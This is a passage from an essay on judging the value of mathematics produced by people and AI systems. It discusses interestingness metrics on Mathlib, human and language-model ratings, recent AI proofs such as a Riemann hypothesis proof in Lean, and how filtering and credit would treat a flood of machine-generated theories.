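| Later use | 0.581 | 0.677 |
| Language-model judge | 0.759 | 0.549 |

Later use was the best of the three guides for definitions, and the judge did little better than guessing. The weights that predict main results well gave only 0.522 when Gangloff applied them to definitions. The advantage of later use fits the counts by Li and colleagues. Among definitions that introduce a new kind of object, the most used include categories (44,487 uses), the real numbers (26,637) and topological spaces (25,310). These are central concepts of modern mathematics, whereas the most used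 theorems are rules for handling equations.

Gangloff used 7,577 definitions that were in Mathlib on 1 July 2024 to test whether a definition's form helps predict if it will be among the most used tenth in a later version. Adding form to a model that already included how much people were using each definition did not improve the predictions. Form was hardly more help in predicting which definitions' use would grow fastest.

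This would make Turing's definition hard to judge in 1900. It consists of a few finite sets and a function, as countless worthless definitions do, and nobody outside the parcel had used it. In Gangloff's data, the most informative evidence about definitions appears only later, which supports Tao's view that fruitfulness depends on the future.

The result is limited because Gangloff designed his features with theorems in mind. None of them measures whether several different definitions lead to the same concept, which was the most promising sign in the case of Turing machines. He says that better features might do more. The parcel also contained theorems, so the judges could have valued the definition because it made the universal machine theorem possible. Gangloff suggests that automated systems could similarly keep a new definition provisionally, prove results with it and judge it by those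 results.

### The reasons people give

Records of what people chose do not include their reasons. Pedro Quaresma and Pierluigi Graziani therefore designed a survey to ask experts what makes theorems in geometry interesting, described in *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry* (2024). Respondents would describe an occasion in a class or lecture when they had called a theorem interesting, and explain why. They would also name interesting theorems and give at least five adjectives for their choice. The first invitations would go to members of a network of 49 experts in 19 countries.

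According to Gangloff, the results, which appeared in 2026, identify six dimensions of interest:

- simplicity and clarity
- surprise
- conceptual depth
- usefulness
- aesthetic value
- historical or pedagogical relevance

In 1900 Turing's theory would have done well on surprise but had no historical relevance, because it settled no known problem. Gangloff's features also do not record whether a theorem answers an old question, although he thinks researchers could add this from lists of open problems.

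People don't always judge the way they say they do. In *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, Inglis and Aberdein used methods from social psychology to study how mathematicians describe proofs. They found almost no relationship between beauty and simplicity, although Hardy and many others have linked beauty in mathematics with economy. They also found four dimensions in the descriptions, which they called aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision.

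Language models can reach the same verdicts as people for different reasons. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with some experience of college mathematics to rate problems based on American school competitions. Participants thought about each problem for at least a minute before scoring it from 0 to 100 for interest and for difficulty. The researchers excluded anyone who gave "What is 28 + 13?" more than 90 for interest. Twelve language models rated the same problems.

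The models' average ratings accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in people's average ratings of how interesting the problems were, depending on the model. When the researchers split the people into two halves, one half's ratings accounted for 72% of the variation in the other half's. By this measure, the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But most models failed to reproduce the range of people's opinions about each problem.

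People and models also gave different reasons. Mishra and colleagues asked 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad how much various factors matter, such as a simple and elegant statement. The contestants' answers ranged from "not important" to "very important" for every factor, while most models gave only one or two different answers in 50 attempts. Models trained to reason step by step also nearly equated interest with difficulty. Their ratings of the two shared at least 90% of their variation, compared with an average of 47% for people. A judge that equated them would underrate the halting theorem, which is easy to prove.

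### Judging what a machine has written

People wrote nearly all the mathematics in these tests, but an automated mathematician's judge would have to assess work by machines. Mishra and colleagues had three language models write competition problems, which 30 people rated without knowing their source. The best model judge's ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with people's, which accounts for about 11% of the variation. Models that had agreed well with people about human problems were no better than the others at judging the machine-written ones. The sample was small and school problems are very different from research, but a judge's success on human mathematics may not carry over to mathematics written by machines.

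Gangloff found a related weakness. A language model wrote slightly altered versions of 1,467 singled-out theorems, such as special cases, weaker statements and generalisations, and he kept the versions that a prover could prove. The judge ranked the real theorem first 34% of the time, compared with 21% for guessing.

Weights trained for this task reached a success rate of 55%, but one feature measured how well a statement fitted the text before it in its Mathlib file. People had written that text to lead up to the real theorem, so this feature favoured it. Without the feature, the success rate fell to 33%, and the weights still mostly reflected patterns in how the model wrote the altered versions. When Gangloff trained the weights without any special cases and then tested them on some, they scored the special case above the real theorem 84% of the time.

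### What a record of choices leaves out

All these data record which mathematics people selected, so they can show that taste is predictable and widely shared, but not that it is right. Gangloff calls what he measured interestingness "as practised", which he says includes the habits and blind spots of the people who chose.

Every theorem in his Mathlib data was there because somebody had thought it belonged in the library. The comparison is therefore mostly between important theorems and the lemmas that support them. A judge could be good at telling these apart and still fail to distinguish a valuable new theory from a worthless one.

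A model trained on human judgments is also scored as correct when it rejects a good theorem that people neglected. If a model had been trained in 1850 on the algebra that mathematicians then admired, ranking Grassmann's theory above Hamilton's quaternions would have lowered its score, and training would have adjusted its weights to make that ranking less likely. The model therefore learns to overlook the kinds of work that people tend to overlook, whereas random oversights only make the data noisier.

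Unfamiliar work may be one such kind. Gangloff's shared weights lower a theorem's score when a general language model assigns its wording a low probability. This may be only because the model was trained on text about famous theorems, which makes their wording more predictable. But a system that used these weights to choose what to develop would still give a new theory a lower score because its wording was unfamiliar.

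Gangloff partly answers the objection that he measured only a fashion. If he had, weights fitted to Mathlib should work less well in communities that don't share the fashion, so he tested them on the libraries of two other proof assistants, Metamath and HOL Light, which have different communities and different logics. Using only the five features that all the libraries share, the Mathlib weights scored 0.769 on Metamath's version of the list of 100 theorems, almost equal to the 0.778 for weights fitted to Metamath itself. On HOL Light's theorems named after people, they scored 0.749, against 0.715 for HOL Light's own weights. Weights fitted to research papers from 2010–2018 also predicted what authors emphasised in 2025 and 2026 almost as well as weights fitted to the new papers.

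This is some evidence that the taste is more than one group's habit, but it would be stronger if the groups were more independent. All three libraries use the same list of 100 theorems, and their contributors learned much the same mathematics at university. Formal mathematics in Lean is also concentrated in Mathlib, which holds 90.5% of the 388,105 entries that *TheoremGraph* (2026) counts in 25 Lean libraries. The agreement between authors in 2010 and 2026 spans 16 years, less than half the time between the parcel and Turing's paper. A harder test would be whether a taste learned from what reviewers praised in 1900 predicts what mathematicians valued in 1950.

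The agreement also did not hold for elementary laws, such as the commutative law. Many of Metamath's named results are laws of this kind rather than theorems named after people. Mathlib's weights scored 0.416 on them, which is worse than guessing. These laws are basic to the subject but have short proofs, so weights that favour long and deep proofs rank them low.

If taste is as widely shared as these data suggest, then when one judge rejects a theory, the next is more likely to reject it too. Galois's memoir survived its rejection because Liouville judged it differently from the two academicians. The individual differences that Gangloff found among authors are small, but they may lead someone to take up a theory that everyone else has passed over. A system that gave all its judges the shared weights would remove those differences.

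## Whether usefulness or explanation would reveal the value

A taste that nearly all judges share would do less harm if something could correct it. This might happen in three ways, each of which is an objection to the third premise, that judges cannot see a theory's value from what they receive. A rejected theory might soon solve a problem that people care about. A machine working on hard problems might need the same concepts as people, in which case its theories would look familiar from the start. Or the machine could explain what its theory is for.

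### Solving a problem people already have

Mathematicians who find a theory's definitions arbitrary can still notice that it answers a question they could not, as logicians did when Turing's theory settled the Entscheidungsproblem. The theory doesn't have to solve a famous problem. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sanderson says that most mathematicians would not describe their work as aiming at the next open problem. Many work on the Langlands program, a web of conjectured connections between number theory and other fields that Robert Langlands first sketched in a letter in 1967. They would welcome a theory that supplied a missing connection, even if it solved nothing else. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) describes a looser test of a good framework, which is whether it keeps turning up in different branches of mathematics and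 other people adopt it. However, someone must already know the framework to notice that it keeps turning up.

A theory can pass these tests only if people already have the problem it solves or know the fields it connects. Fermat's Last Theorem shows how long that can take. It states that x<sup>n</sup> + y<sup>n</sup> = z<sup>n</sup> has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, and its proof connects two large theories, those of elliptic curves and modular forms. As Sanderson points out, mathematicians had to build both theories before anyone could ask whether they were connected. A reader who knew only one of them could not have seen the connection.

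AI provers may also solve the problems that would have shown how useful a later, deeper theory was. Abel had already shown that there is no general formula for equations of degree five, so Galois could not offer that result as evidence for his theory. Patel imagines AI systems finding direct arguments like Abel's for many important conjectures, and leaving people or later AIs to look for the ideas behind them.

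Tao (2026) had a related worry about the Navier–Stokes problem in early September. Computational fluid dynamics is a mature subject, so an answer would hardly change weather forecasting. Tao had hoped that AI tools would help solve the problem and prepare the field's next round of progress, but he now feared that a mostly AI-generated solution would contaminate the problem as a source of further advances. OpenAI's model solved the problem that month. A later theory could still earn some credit for a shorter proof, but a second proof usually attracts less attention.

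### Whether hard problems lead to familiar concepts

People invent general concepts partly because hard problems are unmanageable without them. Patel suggests that a machine would have the same reason to look for them. If natural concepts are the easiest way to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a machine trying to prove it should find them, and people should then be able to follow the proof.

Sanderson thinks this depends on how the machine does it, since experts can follow a link between known fields much faster than they can learn a new theory. He adds that the machine might instead just work harder and produce thousands of pages of reasoning without any new theory, and people would have to find whatever ideas were in them.

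Two AI results from the spring of 2026 connected known ideas, and mathematicians absorbed both quickly. One disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős's best examples were square grids. Suppose neighbouring points in the grid are 1/√65 apart. Because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², two points are exactly one unit apart if they are separated by 8 columns and 1 row, or by 7 columns and 4 rows. Counting every direction, a point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance 1.

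Numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways give more pairs, but the total still grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős thought the limit was n<sup>1 + C/log log n</sup> for some constant C. OpenAI's model found arrangements with more pairs using algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the whole numbers. Physics World quotes Arul Shankar, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, as saying the proof shows that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Patel, who says he cannot follow the mathematics, notes that specialists could read the model's reasoning, which used known concepts and ordinary language. The grid already relies on a fact about sums of squares, so number theorists had a familiar place to start.

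The other result was a proof of Erdős problem 1196, which is about primitive sets, meaning sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as {6, 10, 15} or the set of all primes. Roughly, Erdős wanted to know whether the sum of 1/(a log a) over all members a of a primitive set is at most about 1 when every member is large. In April 2026 Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, got a proof of less than a page from ChatGPT. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that earlier attempts began by translating the problem into probability theory. ChatGPT worked directly with the whole numbers, though Tao saw that its solution implied a link with probability.

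Sanderson describes the idea as a random walk that uses the von Mangoldt function Λ(d), which is log p if d is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. Its values at the divisors of n add up to log n. For n = 12, the divisors 2, 4 and 3 contribute log 2, log 2 and log 3, which add up to log 12. Dividing each by log 12 gives about 0.28, 0.28 and 0.44, which add up to 1 and so can serve as the chances of dividing 12 by 2, 4 or 3. Repeating this from each new number produces a walk in which every number divides the one before.

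A primitive set cannot contain two numbers from the same walk. The walk therefore lands on at most one member of the set, so the probabilities of landing on each member add up to at most 1. With a suitable start, the probability of landing on a large number a is close to 1/(a log a), which gives Erdős's bound.

Jared Duker Lichtman, a specialist on primitive sets at Stanford University, called the proof a "Book Proof", Erdős's term for a proof so elegant that God would have written it down. He also compared it to a chess opening that players had missed because of "human aesthetics and convention". Daniel Litt, at the University of Toronto, was less excited and called the result "reasonably interesting". If Lichtman is right, specialists missed a short proof for 60 years because of their taste, but the same taste let them recognise its quality as soon as they read it.

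A more important result in October, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, followed the same pattern. The Riemann hypothesis is that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all have real part 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that their real parts all stay below some fixed number less than 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had expected a proof to need new concepts, but OpenAI's model found hidden connections between old ones. Within two weeks, number theorists had begun to unpack the proof. They included Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, who had pioneered some of the techniques it used.

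These cases give Patel some support. But people could read the proofs quickly because they used old concepts, so they are poor evidence about proofs that need new ones. The two from the spring also predate AI's longer proofs. Castelvecchi reported in May that AI models could write proofs of three or four pages at most, a limit they had far exceeded by November. Quick understanding was not typical either. Pagel describes the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in 2026 as mostly unintelligible to people.

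Patel also assumes that whatever makes a problem easier for people makes it easier for a machine. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, so they need short names for the things they use often. A machine with a much larger working memory needs them less. Letovsky points out that an AI can make a proof longer and harder to understand by leaving out definitions that would remove repetition. And if a program extends a library without trying to solve anything, it has no hard problem that would lead it to natural concepts.

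An AI could produce more mathematics than people could read, even if they found all its concepts natural. When Kontorovich wrote about "Alien math" in 2023, his examples of what an AI might discover were perfectoid spaces and infinity categories, which people had invented and now use. He wondered whether an AI might produce such concepts too fast for people to keep up.

### A human theory that other people could not absorb

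Sanderson's closest example of an alien theory is the work of Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected number theorist in Kyoto. In 2012 Mochizuki posted about 500 pages on what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory, including a claimed proof of the abc conjecture.

The conjecture is about sums a + b = c, where a, b and c are positive whole numbers with no common factor. Let r be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 5 + 16 = 21, r is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, which is larger than c. For 1 + 8 = 9, r is 2 × 3 = 6, which is smaller than c. According to the conjecture, c is rarely much larger than r. More exactly, for any exponent k greater than 1, only finitely many sums have c greater than r<sup>k</sup>.

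Number theorists had good reason to try to understand the proof, because the problem and the author were both famous. They held workshops in Oxford and Kyoto, and Mochizuki wrote surveys and answered questions. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing the proof with him and concluded that one essential step did not work. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. A Kyoto journal published the papers in 2021, but the dispute continued. In June 2026 Sanderson said the solution was probably incorrect.

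If Scholze and Stix are right, readers were right to give up, so this is not a clear case of unrecognised value. It does show that a new theory can remain unclear to other experts even when it addresses a famous problem, has a reputable author and has been explained for years.

A machine-checked proof of the abc conjecture would have helped, because much of the dispute over Mochizuki's proof was about whether one step was valid. Readers who got stuck would at least have known that there was something to understand. Sanderson thinks knowing this would be a huge help in understanding AI proofs, since research mostly consists of being wrong. But Lean could have confirmed the conjecture without showing whether Mochizuki's theory was useful for anything else.

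### Asking the machine to explain

Sanderson explains mathematics for a living. He used to think that AI systems would prove theorems and mathematicians would move into his kind of work. He now suspects that AI will explain and distil ideas better than most people can. People with very original ideas, such as Einstein and Shannon, often write very clearly, so he thinks the same ability may produce both. Galois and Grassmann are obvious exceptions.

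In 2023 Kontorovich described a "nightmare scenario" in which AI produces an incomprehensible, million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis and mathematicians like him spend the rest of their lives trying to understand it. He added in a footnote that another AI might digest the proof and explain it to them.

A good explanation can be much harder to find than a correct proof. Sanderson mentions Timothy Chow's introduction to forcing. Mathematicians used this technique to complete the proof that the usual axioms cannot settle the continuum hypothesis, a question about sizes of infinity. Chow called forcing an unsolved expository problem because people had the proof but still lacked a satisfying account of why it worked.

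An AI company also has to want its results explained. The mathematician Sophie Huiberts writes in *This is normal bad work* (2026) that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to say which steps needed new ideas and which were already known. She says that badly explained ideas do not enter the canon until their author fixes the exposition. She accuses OpenAI of ignoring this duty by splitting its October results into hundreds of files without properly crediting earlier ideas.

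A clear explanation may also describe a different argument from the one that Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen analysed OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one (summarised in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). A reader could therefore study the written proof carefully and learn an argument that no machine had verified.

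### Two weeks with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The proof that Alpöge and Claude released on 20 November was very close to Kontorovich's nightmare. Its 17 million lines of Lean code filled 175,187 files. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one file contained comments. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages and Alpöge chose not to post them, so there was no paper to read.

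The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and said they looked forward to work explaining its new ideas. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked it the least "digested" of three new AI-assisted results. He noted that mathematicians could at least ask a human author about it. But Alpöge had not yet mastered all the mathematics involved.

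A long Lean proof need not contain strange ideas. Much of the proof's length came from familiar material. Jay reports that volunteers who mapped the code found that the final argument needed only 6.6% of it. The rest built tools, many of them established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is also millions of lines long, yet number theorists have understood that theorem's proof since the 1990s.

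The volunteers also tried to shorten the proof by deleting code that the final theorem did not use, but this removed at most about 8%. Rewriting the proof shortened it far more. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. By Jay's rough conversion, this would fill fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that this version passed every check the following day. A second edition, with explanations and a guide for readers, has about 300,000 lines. These rewrites support Letovsky's suggestion that an opaque AI proof may have an equivalent version that is shorter and easier to understand.

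The overall plan is now fairly clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three parts:

1. Number theory gives an upper limit on certain weighted sums over primes. The limit holds throughout very long stretches of numbers, each running from some large Y to Y<sup>3/2</sup>, and there are such stretches as far out as one likes.
2. A zero of the zeta function with real part above 1/2 would affect the sums in a way that is incompatible with this limit, so there are no such zeros.
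3. The zeta function is symmetrical, so any zero with real part below 1/2 would have a mirror image above it. The relevant zeros therefore all have real part exactly 1/2.

Number theorists already knew how to do the second and third parts. The first part is the difficult one. It uses a chain of about √x constructions called theta lifts to control the sum up to x, and methods from several advanced areas of number theory. Torres quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

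People have used AI to make sense of this part too. By 22 November Rubinstein had posted a 265-page draft guide to the proof, which he wrote with three AI systems in the style of classical number theory. It shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality about primes. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen statements, none of which it proves outright, and lists what remains to be written up. The guide makes the plan much clearer, but someone who finished it would still not know why the main inequality is true.

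Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. The day before, Pagel had written that nobody had read the original 17 million lines. She expected them to contain new links between branches of mathematics, but said no one knew where. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas.

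This is fast progress for two weeks, and Sanderson may well be right about AI's ability to explain. But mathematicians and Anthropic put in so much effort because they already cared about the Riemann hypothesis. If the same 17 million lines had developed a theory that nobody had asked for, it is hard to imagine volunteers mapping the code, a company rewriting it within a week, or hundreds of people coming to a lecture. An explanation can show readers why a theory is valuable, but somebody first has to decide that the theory is worth explaining and reading about.

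### Theories that would still be exposed

The third premise is therefore false for many of the theories a machine might produce. A theory that solves an open problem will get attention, even if its proof is far too long to read. A theory that connects two fields people already know will also get attention.

The premise is most plausible for a theory that is built on new concepts and answers no existing question, especially if it is one of thousands. The machine could explain such a theory, but judges would have no particular reason to choose that explanation over the others.

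Turing machines would have been one of the easier cases in 1900, because the judges could have understood the comparison with a clerk. Other theories may have no such comparison. Mochizuki's papers gained serious readers because he claimed they proved the abc conjecture. Hardly anyone would have started reading them otherwise, and even the serious readers struggled.

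## Judging AI-generated mathematics when most of it is trivial

An automated mathematician could explain every theory it produced, but nobody could read all the explanations. Checking the proofs would not filter out the worthless theories, because they can also be correct. *Flood and Harvest* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how easy such mathematics is to produce. The paper's short script produced and verified an impressive-looking equation that contains π, the golden ratio φ and the Riemann zeta function. But φ² − φ is 1, −2ζ(0) is also 1, and the rest simplifies in the same way, so the equation amounts to 1 + 1 = 2.

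A judge who receives a million theories a year can't spend months on each, as they could if they received only one. They have to reject nearly all of them after a glance, and even a low error rate then makes it hard to find the few that are valuable.

### Filtering a million theories

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a machine produces a million theories, of which ten are valuable. A filter keeps 90% of the valuable theories and 1% of the others, which would make it better than the judges Gangloff tested on Mathlib. It keeps nine valuable theories and about 10,000 worthless ones. If mathematicians have time to read 1,000 of these, chosen at random, they will find about one valuable theory. The filter discards one of the ten, and about eight more are missed because mathematicians don't have time to read everything it keeps.

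Now suppose five of the ten valuable theories are unlike anything the filter's designers had seen. The filter still keeps 90% of the familiar theories but only half of the unfamiliar ones. On average, 4.5 familiar and 2.5 unfamiliar theories survive.

| Filter | Valuable theories kept | Worthless theories kept | Valuable theories in 1,000 readings | Unfamiliar ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
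| None | 10 | 999,990 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Keeps 90% of all valuable theories | 9 | 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Misses half of the unfamiliar ones | 7 | 10,000 | 0.7 | 0.25 |

The filter's overall success rate falls only from 90% to 70%, but it loses five times as many unfamiliar theories. Mathematicians would have to read about 4,000 theories, instead of about 2,200, to find one that is both valuable and unfamiliar.

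Rejecting more of the worthless theories would help most. If the original filter kept 0.1% of them instead of 1%, only about 1,000 would remain, and readers could find nearly all nine valuable theories. But a stricter filter usually rejects more valuable theories too, starting with the unfamiliar ones if it selects partly for familiarity.

The designers would be very unlikely to discover these mistakes by sampling what the filter rejected. In the original example, it rejects 989,991 theories, only one of which is valuable, so a random sample of 1,000 has about a 0.1% chance of containing it. The designers would have to plant theories whose worth they already knew and count how many the filter accepted.

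*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) applies this method to tests for automated science. In one test, a simplified description of a physical system passes if it predicts its own future. The researchers tried a description that replaces every state of the system with zero. It passed for 124 of 129 chaotic systems because it correctly predicted that zero would stay zero. It failed every time on a further test, which checked whether the description preserved information about chosen measurements.

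Designers can easily plant worthless mathematics to test a filter, but the only valuable theories they can plant are ones they already know. The filter might keep 90% of those and still miss half of the unfamiliar valuable ones without the designers noticing.

### Why a broad search produces trivia

Li and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a machine can guarantee reaching most of the valuable mathematics that nobody has written down only if it also produces trivia. The output of such a machine would therefore need a filter.

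Their model has three sets of statements. F contains every statement a proof assistant would accept. H is the part of F that is valuable. The literature is part of H and contains a share α of it. In each round, the machine receives one more statement from the literature, uses the proof assistant to check any number of statements, and outputs one new statement. The output is false if it lies outside F, trivial if it lies in F but not in H, and valuable if it lies in H.

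The model does not define "valuable" any further. H is an unknown set, and the machine can learn about it only from examples in the literature. The proof assistant does not help because it answers questions only about F, so it gives the same answers for any two candidates for H that lie inside the same F.

Li and colleagues measure coverage by putting the valuable statements in a fixed order and finding what share of the first N the machine eventually outputs. Coverage is the lowest share that persists as N grows. For one family of cases, where the literature contains a share α of valuable mathematics, they prove that a machine allowed to output only finitely many trivial statements can guarantee coverage of at most α/2. Without that limit, the best guarantee is 1 − α/2. If α were 10%, these figures would be 5% and 95%.

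The main idea of the proof works with even numbers in place of statements and α = 1/2.

1. Suppose the literature lists only 2, 6, 10, 14 and so on. This fits a narrow possibility, in which only these numbers are valuable, and a wide one, in which all even numbers are valuable and the literature contains half of them. Odd numbers are trivial in both cases.
2. The machine sees the same literature and gets the same answers from the proof assistant in both cases, so it cannot find out which is true.
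3. The numbers 0, 4, 8, 12 and so on are trivial in the narrow case but valuable in the wide case. A machine that must avoid endless trivia in the narrow case can output only finitely many of them. In the wide case, it therefore misses nearly all of them.
4. The machine must also compete with the literature for 2, 6, 10 and so on, because its outputs have to be new. In the worst case, the literature keeps taking the smallest unused number, and the machine gets only every other one. Half of a half is a quarter, which is α/2.
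5. Suppose the machine instead outputs the smallest unused even number in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and competes with the literature in the other rounds. It eventually outputs every multiple of four. In the wide case, its coverage is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and the literature contains the rest.

In the narrow case, the fifth step keeps producing trivial outputs forever, but less and less often. After a million rounds, only 1,000 of the outputs, or 0.1%, are trivial.

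Exploring so rarely is slow. In a simulation with α = 1/3, the machine took 45 million rounds to cover 83% of the first 10,000 valuable statements. About 6,700 of these were missing from the literature, and the machine could find only one in each square-numbered round. A company that wanted results sooner would have to explore more often and accept a larger share of trivia.

The mathematics of 1900 was consistent with an idea of valuable mathematics that included computation, and also with one that did not. A machine that stopped trying unfamiliar definitions after a fixed number of failures might never have reached Turing's definition.

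But the model leaves out much of what makes judging hard. Its outputs are single statements instead of theories, everything in its literature is valuable, and H never changes, which would mean that Turing machines were as valuable in 1900 as in 1936. The theorem is also about worst-case guarantees, so a lucky machine might do better. In another example from Li and colleagues, one well-chosen statement rules out every narrower candidate for H, and the machine can eventually output valuable statements without any trivia.

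The model also leaves out readers, so a valuable statement counts as covered once the machine has output it, even if nobody ever notices it. Li and colleagues suggest keeping a complete archive for exploration and a separate, filtered selection for people. The archive would have the guaranteed coverage, but most of the unfamiliar theories in the earlier example could still go unread.

### An exhaustive search that people could follow

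The search through systems of algebra that Sanderson mentioned shows what people can do with a large and mostly dull collection. Tao and more than thirty collaborators describe it in *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025). They studied sets with one operation, written ◇, that combines any two elements into a third. A law is an equation that must hold for all elements, such as the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x.

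There are 4,694 different laws that use the operation at most four times. The project's goal was to determine, for each ordered pair, whether every system that obeys the first law must also obey the second. That gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. Between September 2024 and April 2025, people and automatic provers answered all of them, and Lean checked the answers.

Much of what the search covered was trivial. Of the 4,694 laws, 1,496 force all the elements to be equal, so only a system with a single element obeys them. The 4,694 laws fall into 1,415 classes of equivalent laws. About 37% of the possible implications were true, but only 10,657 of these needed direct proofs, because the rest followed from combining them.

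Computers refuted most of the false implications by finding small examples, such as a multiplication table that obeys one law but not the other. Perhaps two dozen needed special constructions, the hardest of which took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean. The project also asked the same questions about finite systems, where one case and its mirror image remained unsolved. Automated tools had reduced 22 million questions to a short list for people, but they selected those questions by difficulty, and a difficult question can still be unimportant.

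One of the unexpected finds was a family of systems that the project called weak central groupoids. Ordinary central groupoids obey

x = (y ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ z).

For example, ordered pairs form a central groupoid if (a, b) ◇ (c, d) means (b, c). When each entry has n possible values, there are n² pairs, and every finite central groupoid likewise has a square number of elements. The weaker law allows more systems. All the finite ones the project found had n² or 2n² elements, but nobody could prove that every finite one does.

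Weak central groupoids were new, but Donald Knuth and others had already studied central groupoids, so people could compare the weak ones with a known pattern and had an obvious question to ask. The case is encouraging for theories close to existing mathematics, but a theory far from it would be easier to miss.

The appearance of a law can also be a poor guide. Law number 543 is

x = y ◇ (z ◇ (x ◇ (y ◇ z))).

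The law x − (y − (z − (x − y))) = z looks arbitrary, but subtraction obeys it. Alfred Tarski proved that every system that obeys it is subtraction in some commutative group. A judge who rejected the law because it looked ugly would have rejected a complete description of commutative groups, which are central to algebra.

Longer laws soon make an exhaustive search impractical. Adding the 57,882 laws that use the operation exactly five times would raise the number of questions to about 3.9 billion. A law that describes division in all groups uses the operation eight times and is number 42,323,216 on the project's list.

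People have searched Turing machines in a similar way. In the Busy Beaver Challenge, which Bolan and colleagues mention, participants analysed about 180 million machines and proved that no halting five-state machine runs for longer than the one Marxen and Buntrock found in 1989. But that search started from Turing's definition. Finding the definition itself would mean searching through possible kinds of structure, which far outnumber the laws for a single operation.

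### Keeping rejected theories and scoring them again

If judges had rejected the parcel of 1900 but kept it in a searchable archive, a later judge could have reconsidered it. Once Hilbert posed the Entscheidungsproblem in the 1920s, a program could have searched the archive for theories about procedures. A successful search might have saved about ten years. But without Turing's explanation, a search by topic could easily have failed to connect a question about logic with a device that moves along a tape.

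Scoring theories repeatedly takes far more resources than storing them. Comparing a million theories with a thousand new problems takes a billion comparisons. If a filter wrongly accepts 1% of worthless theories and its errors change each time, each round also produces about 10,000 more theories for people to read. It would be better to rescore a theory only when something relevant appears, such as a new problem or a new field that uses similar definitions.

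An archive could also discourage people from developing the theories in it. Bessis announced what he regards as his best theorem on his last conference slide, but never wrote it up. He hoped a younger mathematician would develop it, but now thinks that he removed the incentive by claiming the result. Similarly, in 1942 Weyl rejected Post's early work because others had already published the results. If an unread file from 1900 had counted as prior discovery, Turing's paper might have seemed less worth writing. The archive should therefore establish who or what found a theory first without taking credit away from people who later make it useful.

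Bessis describes a related dispute in formal mathematics. The start-up Math Inc produced about 200,000 lines of Lean code that verified Maryna Viazovska's Fields Medal-winning results on sphere packing. Mathlib's contributors, who had been working on the same results for years, were angry. The company had taken the credit for finishing first, but its code lacked definitions that others could easily reuse, and there was little reward left for improving it. Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into a layer that people understand, such as Mathlib, and another that he calls "Mathslop".

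He also wrote that AI could hardly do this kind of cleaning up. Since then, Sernau has worked with Claude to write a much shorter version of November's Riemann hypothesis proof, which shows that AI can do some of it. But tidying a million rejected theories would still take far more resources than storing them.

### Credit for definitions

Bessis calls the existing system of rewards a theorem economy. Mathematicians make progress by inventing concepts, but they get jobs and prizes for proving theorems. He thinks this used to work well because people could rarely prove a major conjecture without a new idea, so a proof was good evidence of one. That evidence is lost if a machine can solve famous problems without new ideas. He imagined an AI company proving the Riemann hypothesis with two million lines of Lean that nobody could understand, although he did not expect exactly that to happen.

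To make up for this, he suggests a scale for mathematical AI, like the levels used for self-driving cars. It would cover concepts, questions and explanations, and solving a set of test problems would earn only a modest rating. The ratings would be partly subjective, but he thinks mathematicians should accept that because choosing test problems is subjective too.

Such credit would not have led anyone to recognise the value of the parcel of 1900, because judges would still have needed to know that Turing's definition deserved it. It might have helped Post in 1921, when he expected journals to reject his work. A journal that welcomed a promising definition with a clearly stated conjecture might have given him a reason to submit.

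The main drawback of giving credit for definitions is that they are even easier to produce than theorems. If every new definition earned credit, a machine could earn it by mass-producing them. Bessis quotes the mathematician Peter Scholze, who cares most about definitions but thinks that nobody can find the right ones by pure thought and that people need to find problems that require a new concept. This suggests giving provisional credit when a definition appears and more when people use it, which also fits Gangloff's finding that later use is the best guide to important definitions. But until somebody tried to use it, Turing's definition would have earned only the same provisional credit as a worthless one.

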